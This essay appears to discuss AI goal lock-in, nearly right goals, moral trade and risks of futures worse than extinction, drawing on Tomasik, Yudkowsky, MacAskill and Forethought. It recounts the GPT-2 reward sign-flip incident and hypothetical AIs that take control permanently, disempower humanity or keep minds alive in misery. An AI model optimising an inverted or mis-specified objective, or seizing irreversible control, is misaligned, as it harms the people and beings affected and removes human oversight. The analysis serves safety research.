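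The 90% figure is a judgment about what people want. Shulman and Bostrom think such a future is easier to describe than to keep stable. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly and soon outnumber humans. If a government then paid everyone an equal basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, but they ask whether it is acceptable to engineer minds to consent. Lock-in could help here, because a permanent AI that enforced the split would remove much of the practical difficulty of keeping it stable.

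The same resources can also serve two value systems at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that hedonists and objective-list theorists might agree to build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

Such overlap could preserve a value that has little weight in an AI's goal, but only if providing it takes little away from what the AI values more. Suppose a linear AI gives bliss a weight of 0.9 and wisdom a weight of 0.1. A universe of mindless bliss scores 1 on bliss and 0 on wisdom, so its total is 0.9. If a wise and blissful society scores 0.95 on bliss and 0.8 on wisdom, its total is 0.935, and the AI builds that instead. If that society scores only 0.9 on bliss, its total drops to 0.89 and the AI chooses mindless bliss. With weights of 0.99 on bliss and 0.01 on wisdom, the AI chooses the wise society only if doing so gives up less than about 0.8% of the bliss.

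Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that two linear views can be combined with little loss when each has a very specific ideal use of a galaxy. In their example of a "narcissism of small differences", Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because nobody can worship two gods at once.

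An AI with nearly right goals can compete with people more than one with very different goals. An AI that wanted only barren asteroids would leave people the habitable planets, while one that wanted to fill every habitable planet with a slightly wrong kind of happiness would compete with people for those planets. The second AI's closeness to human values would help only if people also saw value in its version of happiness.

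### Whether minds would come to agree

Nobody would need to compromise if everyone who reflected for long enough came to want the same future. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of early readers expected this. Those readers also thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it. People can hit a narrow target when they aim at it, as they do when they build aircraft, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would aim at the same future.

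As with the rival theories of wellbeing, today's wide agreement about health, wealth and freedom may hide different ultimate aims. Some of that agreement also reflects pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pushed hard against it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation that the practice should stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now may end up very far apart after much more of it. If reflection is like a random walk, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the amount of reflection, so 10,000 times as much reflection would leave them 100 times as far apart on average.

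Advice from superintelligent AI might remove factual errors and bad reasoning, but people could still ignore it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. Few people would return the present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

Their more general argument is a dilemma. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they are probably strange, and people who learn them may not want to act on them. If there are no such facts, nothing leads different people toward the same view.

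The first half of the dilemma is weaker for AI than for humans, because designers who could choose an AI's motives might build one that wants to do whatever is best, even if that turns out to be strange. The second half applies equally to both.

### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about partial agreement. If a minority reaches the correct moral view and wants to spend most of its resources acting on it, it could bargain with everyone else. This minority might be as small as one person in a million, if everyone has equal power.

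People with different moral views can already gain from such deals. *Moral trade*, an online reference entry, describes Greg, who worries most about animals, and Paul, who worries most about poverty. Greg could donate to an anti-poverty charity if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and both would consider the world better. Similarly, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and total utilitarians could take all the other galaxies, giving each group almost everything it hoped for. People who prefer nearby resources could also trade with people who don't mind distance, and impatient people with patient ones.

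For these deals to work, the parties must be able to trust one another's promises, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts much easier to enforce. The parties also need institutions that allow the trades. A majority could ban something it doesn't care about but a minority values enormously, as most rich countries have done with psychedelic drugs. Above all, power has to be spread widely enough that someone with the right values holds some of it.

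Trade helps linear views least. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in $N$ has altruistic preferences, then about ten in $N$ of the people with roughly linear preferences are altruistic. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, that is 1%. If people with linear preferences end up with nearly all resources in equal shares, and every altruist holds the correct view, the future would be worth about 0.01 on that view without further gains from trade.

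In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill calls compromise the most likely route to a near-best future. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for trade and partial convergence raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. When he sets aside the risk of vast suffering, he is confident only that the figure is comfortably above 1%. These numbers are his personal judgments rather than the output of a model.

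Threats could undo the gains from bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat.

When people do carry out threats, the damage depends on how heavily bads weigh against goods. Suppose that 1% of all resources go into producing the worst things possible and the other 99% are used ideally. If bads and goods weigh the same, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads weigh ten times as much, it is worth 0.89. If they weigh a hundred times as much, it is worth −0.01.

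The next table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The last column covers the case where a small but meaningful share of resources goes into carrying out threats.

| View of value | If nobody carries out threats | If some people do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, bads subtracted first, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, bads subtracted first, bads much heavier | Likely | Unlikely |
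| Ceiling, separate totals for goods and bads | Likely | Unlikely, with a value of zero or less |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless the views combine unusually well | The same, or worse if bads are much heavier |

Laws against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would agree to them or that they would last. They also say they haven't studied threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage them.

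### What is left after lock-in

A single permanent AI has nobody to trade with or be threatened by, unless it meets another civilization. On some views, the absence of threats is a considerable advantage. But with nobody to bargain with, the only compromise that can survive is one its designers built into its goal.

A sole ruler might never provide moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In an example from Forethought's work on these goods, the world has $100 trillion to spend on basic needs, simulations of the people spending the money, or a shared good that everyone values slightly. Each person values their own simulations five billion times as much as the shared good and doesn't value anybody else's simulations.

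| Who decides | Basic needs | Simulations of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Acting together changes the outcome because each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of spending on the shared good, whereas each dollar a sole ruler gives up adds only one.

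The same reasoning applies to AI systems whose goals are partly human. Suppose ten AIs each control one unit of resources, and each gives a weight of 0.1 to human values and 0.9 to a project that none of the others cares about, with linear returns to both. Any one of them ruling alone would spend nothing on human values. If each of the ten spends its unit on its own project, each scores 0.9. But if they all spend their units on human values, each scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, so they could agree to devote all their resources to human values.

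The agreement is fragile, though, because an AI that broke it while the other nine kept it would score 0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Forethought has looked for voluntary contracts that would prevent free-riding and considers the problem surprisingly hard. It currently prefers governments that can tax their citizens and spend the money on goods the citizens vote for.

The agreement also depends on all ten AIs sharing the human part of their goals. If they don't, Carlsmith's doubts about dividing power apply. He is somewhat drawn to the idea that agents who keep one another in check would produce something healthier, but he hasn't found a convincing explanation of why the result would be good for someone whose values none of them holds. Dividing power therefore protects human values best when many of the agents hold them at least weakly.

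Concentrated power can preserve more value than shared power. Suppose each agent wants only one unit of resources for itself and gives the rest to a good that everyone values. A sole ruler with 1,000 units would spend 999 on the shared good, while a hundred such agents dividing the same 1,000 units would spend at most 900, because each would first keep one unit. So a permanent AI might preserve nearly all of the future's value if its errors concern only wants that it can satisfy with few resources.

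One proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, would restore the benefit of having many decision-makers even under a sole ruler. It starts from the idea that the universe may contain a huge number of agents who reason alike but can never meet. If one of them spends money on something they all value, that is evidence that the others do the same, so each has a reason to fund such things. Forethought thinks this could persuade even a dictator to fund shared goods. It would work for a permanent AI only if the AI reasoned in this way, cared about places it can't reach and had enough distant counterparts with overlapping values. Designers would have to settle the AI's way of making decisions before lock-in. Even then, the shared good might turn out to be something humans don't value much.

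That leaves bargains that people make among themselves before anyone builds the permanent AI. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some of these have to be made early because they depend on none of the parties knowing how things will turn out. Nobody can insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to share power while neither knows which of them would otherwise come out ahead.

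Such a deal might not stay available if one country pulls ahead. Suppose each country values a share $x$ of the future at $\sqrt{x}$. When each has a 50% chance of getting everything, the gamble is worth 0.5 to each, while a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71. But if one country's chance rises to 90%, it will refuse any guaranteed share below 81%. If both value resources linearly, neither gains from the deal even at the start, since a guaranteed half is worth the same as the gamble.

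In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Moorhouse (2026) recommends safeguards for early deals, including limits on how much of the future anyone can stake and ways to cancel clearly misconceived agreements, though lock-in would make cancellation impossible. One reader suggested that the two countries build a single AI together and give each country's values some influence within it, because one agent that is unsure about morality can make moral trades more easily than two rivals can. Another proposed agreeing only on general principles of exchange and letting wiser successors interpret them, but under lock-in the AI itself would have to interpret them.

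### The assumption that carries the result

In models of bargaining, several parties are assumed to have power and keep their promises, at least one to hold good values, and few to carry out threats. A well-built goal could make some of these assumptions unnecessary. Designers could write human values into it from the start, multiply its parts instead of adding them, and leave no rival to make threats.

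The most encouraging results depend on how human value grows with resources, which people can't choose. Shulman and Bostrom's split gives humans 0.01% of all resources and the super-beneficiaries the rest. For humans, this may be 90% as good as getting everything, because most people seem to want a limited amount. If long reflection led people to a linear view on which only human lives count, the same split would be only 0.01% as good as getting everything. Flipping a coin with the super-beneficiaries for the whole universe would then have 5,000 times the expected value of the split.

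## Nearly right goals that produce something worse than extinction

In the bargaining models, the future's value fell below zero only when someone carried out threats. But an AI that nobody threatens could also create a future worse than extinction if its goal were close to human values in the wrong way. An AI that wants only paperclips has little reason to fill the universe with minds, but one that wants a universe full of living, feeling beings would create enormous numbers of them, and any mistake in its idea of how to treat them would affect them all.

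An AI with nearly right goals could produce something worse than extinction by pursuing the exact reverse of the intended goal, by preserving life without what makes it bearable, or by creating a mostly good future in which a small share of lives are terrible.

### Why getting closer can make the worst case worse

In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls a goal that is almost right a "near miss". Like Yudkowsky, he starts from the claim that good values don't arise by default. Alignment research moves the AI's goal toward human values, which also makes a near miss more likely. A near-miss AI would probably create many more beings of the kind people sympathize with than a paperclip maximizer would. If it treated them badly, it could cause far more suffering.

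Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100%. The risk is close to zero if nobody does any alignment research and zero if the research succeeds perfectly, so it peaks somewhere in between. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a probability $q$ of making an AI care about minds at all and, independently, the same probability of getting the treatment of those minds right. The chance that the AI cares about minds but treats them wrongly is then $q(1 - q)$, which is 9% at $q = 0.1$, 25% at $q = 0.5$ and 9% again at $q = 0.9$. Nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on, so it is unclear whether more research would raise or lower the risk.

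Near misses also happen between people. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. The staff member who replied called it "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply helped hackers get into the account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm. Another of Tomasik's examples is the Buddhist custom of releasing captive animals out of mercy. It has led to a trade that wouldn't exist if nobody cared about animals, in which some organizations order birds in bulk for release and hunters wait nearby to catch them again.

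### A reversed sign

Putting a minus sign in front of the goal is the simplest way to turn the best outcome into the worst. The table shows three possible futures. The value of −10 for torment is only illustrative.

| Future | Human value | Reversed goal | Paperclip goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing universe | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Universe of paperclips | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Universe of torment | −10 | 10 | 0 |

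The reversed goal contains a perfect description of human values, yet an AI with that goal chooses torment. This is worse than the future the paperclip maximizer chooses, which is only as bad as extinction.

Reversing an AI's goal does more harm the better that goal describes what matters. For example, a reversed AI would torment insects if people had taught it that insects matter, but would otherwise have no reason to. The result also depends on whether the goal counts anything as worse than an empty universe. Tomasik points out that if a goal counted only happiness, an AI with the reversed goal would try to prevent happiness, not create suffering.

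Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Suppose that by default the future would contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but an AI with the reversed goal would create as much suffering as it could. If the chance of a reversal is more than one in a million, giving the AI this goal increases expected suffering. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the millionth is only an example. The calculation also leaves out happiness, and someone who cares about happiness too has much more to gain from a correctly aligned AI.

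### The GPT-2 bug

A reversal of this kind has happened on a small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a particular style, such as with positive sentiment. A reward model learned from people's choices among four continuations at a time, and the language model learned to maximize

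$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for continuation $y$ of passage $x$. The second term is the KL penalty described earlier, which keeps the trained model $\pi$ close to the original model $\rho$ and so keeps its text natural.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model in effect maximized $-r$ while still writing fluent English. The instructions told the human judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, no matter how innocent the opening passage was.

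The team was asleep during the training and noticed the problem only afterward. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a safeguard that would have let any of the human judges halt the training, modeled on the Andon cord that Toyota workers pull to stop the assembly line.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result of the sign error as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was bad by the standard of the judges' instructions, but it was far from the worst text anyone could write and did little harm. The bug is good evidence that a sign error can leave a system's abilities intact, but weak evidence that such an obvious error would survive in an AI about to take control of the world.

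The team could correct the bug because training ended, people could see what the model wrote, and the team could fix the code and start again. A permanent AI's rule would not end, and lock-in would prevent any later fix. Comparing the AI with stored copies of the original system, as described earlier, would detect a sign that flipped after lock-in. But if the sign was already wrong when the operators made the copies, the same check would preserve the error.

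### Keeping the goal far from its opposite

Designers could try to make such a reversal harmless. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 article on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any that would lead to a fate worse than death, meaning an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that contains an exact description of human values breaks this rule, since a small error could turn it into an AI that minimizes them. The description could also help a blackmailer, because the most effective threat against an AI is whatever it considers worst.

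A decoy might protect against a flipped sign, but Yudkowsky expects an arbitrary one to fail. Suppose the goal assigns −100 to a galaxy of torment and −1,000 to a galaxy of paper sheets that carry a certain meaningless code. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill every galaxy with paper, which is no worse than paperclips. But an AI with the correct sign would realize that the sheets are a danger only because its own goal mentions them, so it would leave them out of its successors' goals. A better decoy would be something harmless that would happen at least once anyway and is easy to prevent. The AI would then have a lasting reason to keep it in the goal but would spend little effort preventing it.

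Yudkowsky considers a full description of human values dangerous to include in an early advanced AI and recommends leaving it out. He also recommends that the AI carry out limited tasks and avoid every major side effect that its operators haven't approved. If it learns from labeled examples, people should give death and everything worse than death the same label, so that reversing its goal would not lead it to seek out anything worse than death.

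An AI that steers the whole future can't follow most of this advice. It has to choose between good futures, so its goal must contain much of what people value, and after lock-in no operators can approve its plans. It could still use a single label for every future no better than extinction, but then it might risk a future far worse than extinction for a slightly better chance of a good one. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Plan A has a 60% chance of the best feasible future and otherwise leads to extinction. Plan B has a 61% chance of the best feasible future and otherwise leads to a universe of torment worth −10. Plan A is worth 0.6 and plan B is worth 0.61 − 3.9 = −3.29. An AI that treats torment and extinction as equally bad scores the plans at 0.60 and 0.61, so it chooses plan B.

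A reader of the article similarly objected that such an AI would not help a severely ill person who begs to die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they most want to avoid. To learn how much someone values being free of pain, for example, it has to compare that with being in pain.

### Life without what makes it bearable

Even a goal with every sign correct can lead to something worse than extinction. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and wants as many people as possible to be alive, but gives no weight to how they feel. Keeping one person alive takes one unit, and making that person's life good takes another. A good life is worth 1 and a life without the second unit is worth −1.

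The AI keeps 100 people alive in misery, for a total value of −100. The best choice would have been 50 people with good lives, for a total of 50. If that best future is scaled to 1, the AI's future is worth −2, while a paperclip maximizer's would be worth 0. By most standards, the goal of keeping people alive is closer to human values than the goal of making paperclips, but here it does much more harm. As in the theorems about incomplete goals, the AI sacrifices what its goal omits, which here is quality of life, and that can fall far below zero.

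In Tomasik's version, the AI does care about how the minds feel. People ask it to fill the universe with happy beings, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds minds with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He expects far less suffering per mind than under a reversed goal, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

Concern for more kinds of beings could make this outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so, by Tomasik's crude estimate, an AI might simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. For someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's, a universe of miserable cows would then be 2.8 times as bad as a universe of equally miserable humans.

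Which goal is safest depends on the error. A goal that counts only happiness is relatively safe if its sign flips, but it would lead the AI to build vast numbers of faulty minds. A goal that counts only suffering gives the AI no reason to build those minds, but it would be disastrous if its sign flipped.

### A good future with some terrible lives

A future can be wonderful for nearly everyone and still contain enormous suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that survival doesn't guarantee utopia, though people often expect either utopia or extinction, and that space colonization could produce suffering on a cosmic scale. If one in a million of $10^{22}$ star systems held only terrible lives, there would be $10^{16}$ such systems.

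An AI with nearly right goals could produce an outcome worse than extinction by ignoring one group of beings. If its goal gave no weight to digital minds, it might run them as workers and do nothing about their distress, while humans lived in comfort.

Whether such a future is worse than extinction depends on how heavily terrible lives count. Let $s$ be their share of all lives, let every other life be worth 1, and let each terrible life be worth $-w$. The total is negative when

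$$s > \frac{1}{1 + w}.$$

With MacAskill's weights of four to ten, terrible lives would have to make up between about 9% and 20% of the total. With a weight of 100, about 1% would be enough. The threshold can be far lower on views that total goods and bads separately. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for a life of extreme suffering would consider the future worse than extinction if it contained even one. So, unlike with a reversed goal, people could agree on every fact about the resulting future and still disagree about whether it is worse than extinction.

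### How likely these outcomes are

Goals that aim for suffering are probably a very small part of all possible goals, as Yudkowsky himself points out. Most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that kills everyone, whereas a fate worse than death requires an AI that picks out particular terrible outcomes. He thinks this makes it practical to stay well away from such goals. But developers could be more likely to end up with one than its share of all possible goals suggests, because an ordinary mistake can reverse the sign of a goal.

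Testing should catch most complete reversals. In an online discussion of the GPT-2 bug, one participant who had trained AI systems said he had made this mistake many times, and that the system usually failed to learn. Tomasik adds that error-correcting memory could protect against random hardware faults, and that independent teams could check how the others had specified the goal. An AI with the right goal would also have a strong reason to guard against a later reversal.

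These checks work less well when only one part of the goal is reversed. An AI could value nearly everything correctly and still count the suffering of wrongdoers as good, perhaps even without a bug. Tomasik notes that many Christians and Muslims have considered it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture for not following the right religion. An AI that faithfully copied those values could pass its makers' tests, but the result would be a disaster if people rejected such punishment after long reflection.

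An AI close enough to human values to create minds might also be close enough to protect them from the worst suffering. Tomasik's AI with the slightly wrong idea of happiness might still prevent torture, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate people or animals in agony if that helped its calculations. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create far fewer conscious beings than an aligned AI would. For these reasons, Tomasik isn't sure that near misses cause more suffering overall than other outcomes, though he thinks reversed goals and similar errors could be bad enough to make this true even if they are very unlikely.

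Few people have put numbers on any of this. In the discussion of the GPT-2 bug, the participant who had made sign errors himself estimated that if an untrained AI were accidentally trained on the reverse of its intended objective, the chance of it killing everyone before anyone noticed would be under one in a million. Another participant had initially put the chance of a catastrophe from a reversed goal at roughly one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but lowered his estimate tenfold in response. Both figures are personal guesses, and they aren't directly comparable because the lower one assumes that the error has occurred.

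Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that the risk of astronomical suffering is comparable to the risk of extinction in both severity and probability. Their claim covers every cause of such suffering, not just nearly right goals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports the hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable cause is agents with advanced technology who are willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals. That description fits both a cruel dictator and an AI that uses distressed digital workers.

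Neither Tomasik nor Yudkowsky gives a probability for an AI that keeps minds alive in misery or for a good future that contains some terrible lives. The guesses about an AI whose goals have their sign reversed are a poor substitute, because they rest largely on how easily people would notice the error. An AI that creates a society that looks happy but leaves one kind of mind to suffer could pass tests that an AI with reversed goals would fail at once.

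## Ranking a permanent nearly right goal against extinction

Suppose a nearly right lock-in has value $v = 0.03$, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Any future with $v$ above 0 is better than extinction, so this lock-in is better. But it loses $1 - v = 0.97$ of the best feasible future's value, almost as much as extinction, which loses all of it.

Moorhouse points out that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still contain more joy than all of human history. That is a good reason to prefer such a future to extinction, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller. Similarly, someone who expected to inherit a billion dollars and receives 30 million is still rich but has lost 97% of the inheritance. Whether the comparison with extinction or with the best feasible future matters more depends on the choice people face.

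### Accepting a lock-in or holding out

Suppose designers have finished an AI whose lock-in would be worth $v$. They can switch it on, or discard it and try to build one with a perfect goal. If trying again has a probability $p$ of leading to the best feasible future and otherwise ends in extinction, its expected value is $p$. The designers should therefore switch the AI on only if $v > p$. If $v = 0.03$, they should try again whenever the chance of success is above 3%, but if $v = 0.9$, they should do so only when it is above 90%.

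This rule follows from how the scale defines value, so it doesn't determine $v$ by itself, but it does convert attitudes to gambles into estimates of $v$. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought reports the common-sense intuition that no future is good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction when the alternative is a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who shares that intuition has to value common-sense utopia at 0.001 or more, which still allows nearly all of the future's value to be lost.

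People showed a stronger intuition in Forethought's straw polls, where they generally refused a 50% risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Applying the same reluctance to a whole civilization would imply a value of at least 0.5. Forethought warns that a desire not to die may explain these answers, and few people think about the end of civilization the way they think about their own death.

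Holding out could lead to many outcomes between extinction and the best feasible future. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the future would then achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value on average. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, and failure to survive counts as 0, a future without the AI has an expected value of 0.08, where the best feasible future is worth 1. A permanent AI would improve on that if it were worth 0.12, like the earlier one that gets each of twenty factors 90% right, but not if it were worth 0.03. If surviving futures were worth 0.5 on average, the AI would have to be worth more than 0.4.

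MacAskill did not make this calculation, and he recommends aiming instead for what he calls viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself toward a near-best future without having decided what that future is. He thinks such a society would probably have very low existential risk, many competing moral views and many options still open. If people have a good chance of reaching viatopia, the average future is too low a standard for judging a permanent AI.

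Designers could also delay the lock-in to improve the goal. If a delay raises the value of the lock-in from $v$ to $v'$ but adds a risk $d$ of extinction, it is worthwhile when

$$(1 - d)\,v' > v.$$

Raising the value of a lock-in from 0.9 to 0.95 justifies an extinction risk of up to about 5%. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.06 adds less value but justifies a risk of up to 50%, because extinction would destroy so little. People who expect a nearly right lock-in to be nearly worthless therefore have reason to take very large risks to improve it, while those who expect it to be mostly great have reason to be cautious.

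### Moving probability between outcomes

People can also try to change how likely each outcome is. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the lock-in adds $0.01v$ of expected value. Moving one point from the lock-in to the best feasible future adds $0.01(1 - v)$. Preventing extinction is therefore worth more per point than improving the lock-in when $v$ is above 0.5, and less when $v$ is below 0.5. This is also the threshold for a mostly-great future, although crossing it adds no extra value.

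At $v = 0.03$, moving one percentage point of probability from the lock-in to the best feasible future is worth about 32 times as much as moving one from extinction to the lock-in. At $v = 0.9$, it is worth a ninth as much.

MacAskill makes a similar comparison for the future as a whole. His illustrative figures are an 80% chance of survival and an average value for surviving futures of 10% of the best future's value. With these figures, eliminating every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk. If the chance of survival is 99% and the average value is 1%, the ratio rises to 9,801.

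These ratios measure how much value is at stake but not how hard it would be to gain. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to prioritizing better futures for a surviving humanity is that they are hard to bring about. He also notes that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is more likely to be poorly coordinated or governed, so its future will probably be worse than average. If such a world builds a permanent AI, the AI's goal may also be worse than average, which would lower the value of preventing extinction.

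### When some lock-ins are worse than extinction

Both rules assume that designers know what the lock-in is worth. They may instead face a range of possible errors, most of them tolerable and a few disastrous. Suppose that a share $s$ of the lock-ins they might produce are worth $-k$ and the rest are worth $v$. The expected value is $(1 - s)v - sk$, which is below zero when

$$s > \frac{v}{v + k}.$$

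The table shows the largest share of terrible lock-ins that designers could accept before extinction became the better prospect.

| Value of the other lock-ins | Terrible ones worth −1 | Worth −10 | Worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

The lower $v$ is, the smaller the chance of a terrible outcome needed to make extinction preferable. Someone who thinks an ordinary near miss keeps only 3% of the value, and that the worst ones are worth −100, should prefer extinction to a lock-in with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being terrible. Someone who thinks ordinary near misses keep 90%, with the same worst case, can accept almost nine times that risk.

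The result also depends on how bad a future can get. A view that limits how much value good things can add, but not how much bad things can subtract, can favor extinction. Forethought finds it plausible that making a future of pure suffering ten times as large makes it ten times as bad.

Suppose that the value of goods has a low upper limit and common-sense utopia is close to it. Humanity could reach about $10^{22}$ star systems, and filling them with the worst possible lives would then be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. On that view, an otherwise almost perfect lock-in would be a worse prospect than extinction if it had more than about a one-in-$10^{22}$ chance of this outcome, and no test of an AI could show that the chance is that low.

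### Averaging across moral views

Most people are unsure which moral view is right, and how they combine different views can reverse the ranking. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

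The comparison covers three views, each with a probability of one third. On all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on goods or bads | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on goods only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

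Two of the three views favor the safety-focused option. But averaging across them requires a common unit of value, and each view could have its own. One natural choice is to assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. We could instead assume this about the gap between extinction and the worst feasible future, or between the worst and the best.

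Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views in pairs. Suffering counts in proportion to its amount on both the view without limits and the view that limits only goods, so the worst feasible future is plausibly equally bad on both. The best feasible future is plausibly equally good on the two views that limit goods. With the numbers in this example, the best feasible future then matters 10,000 times as much on the view without limits as on either of the others.

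The next table applies each method to the example's numbers. Each row uses a different unit, with extinction at 0, so values can be compared only within a row.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
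| Bads for one pair, goods for the other | 167 | 1,667 |

The upside-focused option is far worse than extinction under the first method, but about ten times as good as the safety-focused option under the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find that a method giving every view the same variance across possible outcomes makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

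They reject the methods that fix the gap between two extreme outcomes, because the best and worst feasible futures depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe humanity could affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using one of these methods would then have cut the weight of the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been in decisions about outcomes of a known size. It seems absurd for a moral view to lose almost all its weight because more is at stake on it.

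Under the two remaining methods, equal variance and the pairwise comparison, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is largest on the view without limits. Common-sense utopia is nearly worthless on that view, so averaging in this way tends to favor gambling on something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the reply that people who didn't yet know the size of the universe might give the view without limits most of its influence in worlds where vastly more value is possible than in ours. It would then have very little influence here.

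A guaranteed lock-in of common-sense utopia is still better than extinction on all three views, and therefore on any average of them. But if the lock-in also carries a chance of the worst feasible future, extinction can become preferable. By the formula above, this happens when that chance exceeds 44% on the view with both limits, about 0.01% on the view without limits, and about 0.008% on the view that limits only goods. The last two thresholds are low for different reasons. Without limits, common-sense utopia is worth too little to offset much risk. With a limit only on goods, the worst future is so bad that even a very small chance of it outweighs the value of the utopia.

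### What would follow human extinction

Moorhouse and MacAskill set the zero of their scale at an outcome in which no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. Actual human extinction might not lead to that outcome. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought estimates a better than 50% chance that, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilization. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time. Even if no species on Earth rebuilt civilization, Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

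If both probabilities are 50%, the chance that another civilization replaces humanity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If such replacements would on average be as good as a human civilization, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if space stayed empty. People who think it is worth more than that have to believe a human civilization would be better than its likely replacements.

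A permanent AI could prevent another species or aliens from replacing humanity. Forethought expects that an AI that disempowers or kills humanity would probably build a growing civilization. If it expanded through space, it would use the resources that a replacement might have used. The table assumes that value is linear in resources and that any replacement would achieve 10% of the best feasible value on average, which is the upper end of MacAskill's range for humanity. It leaves out any value lost before the replacement arrives.

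| What happens | Who might use the resources later | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
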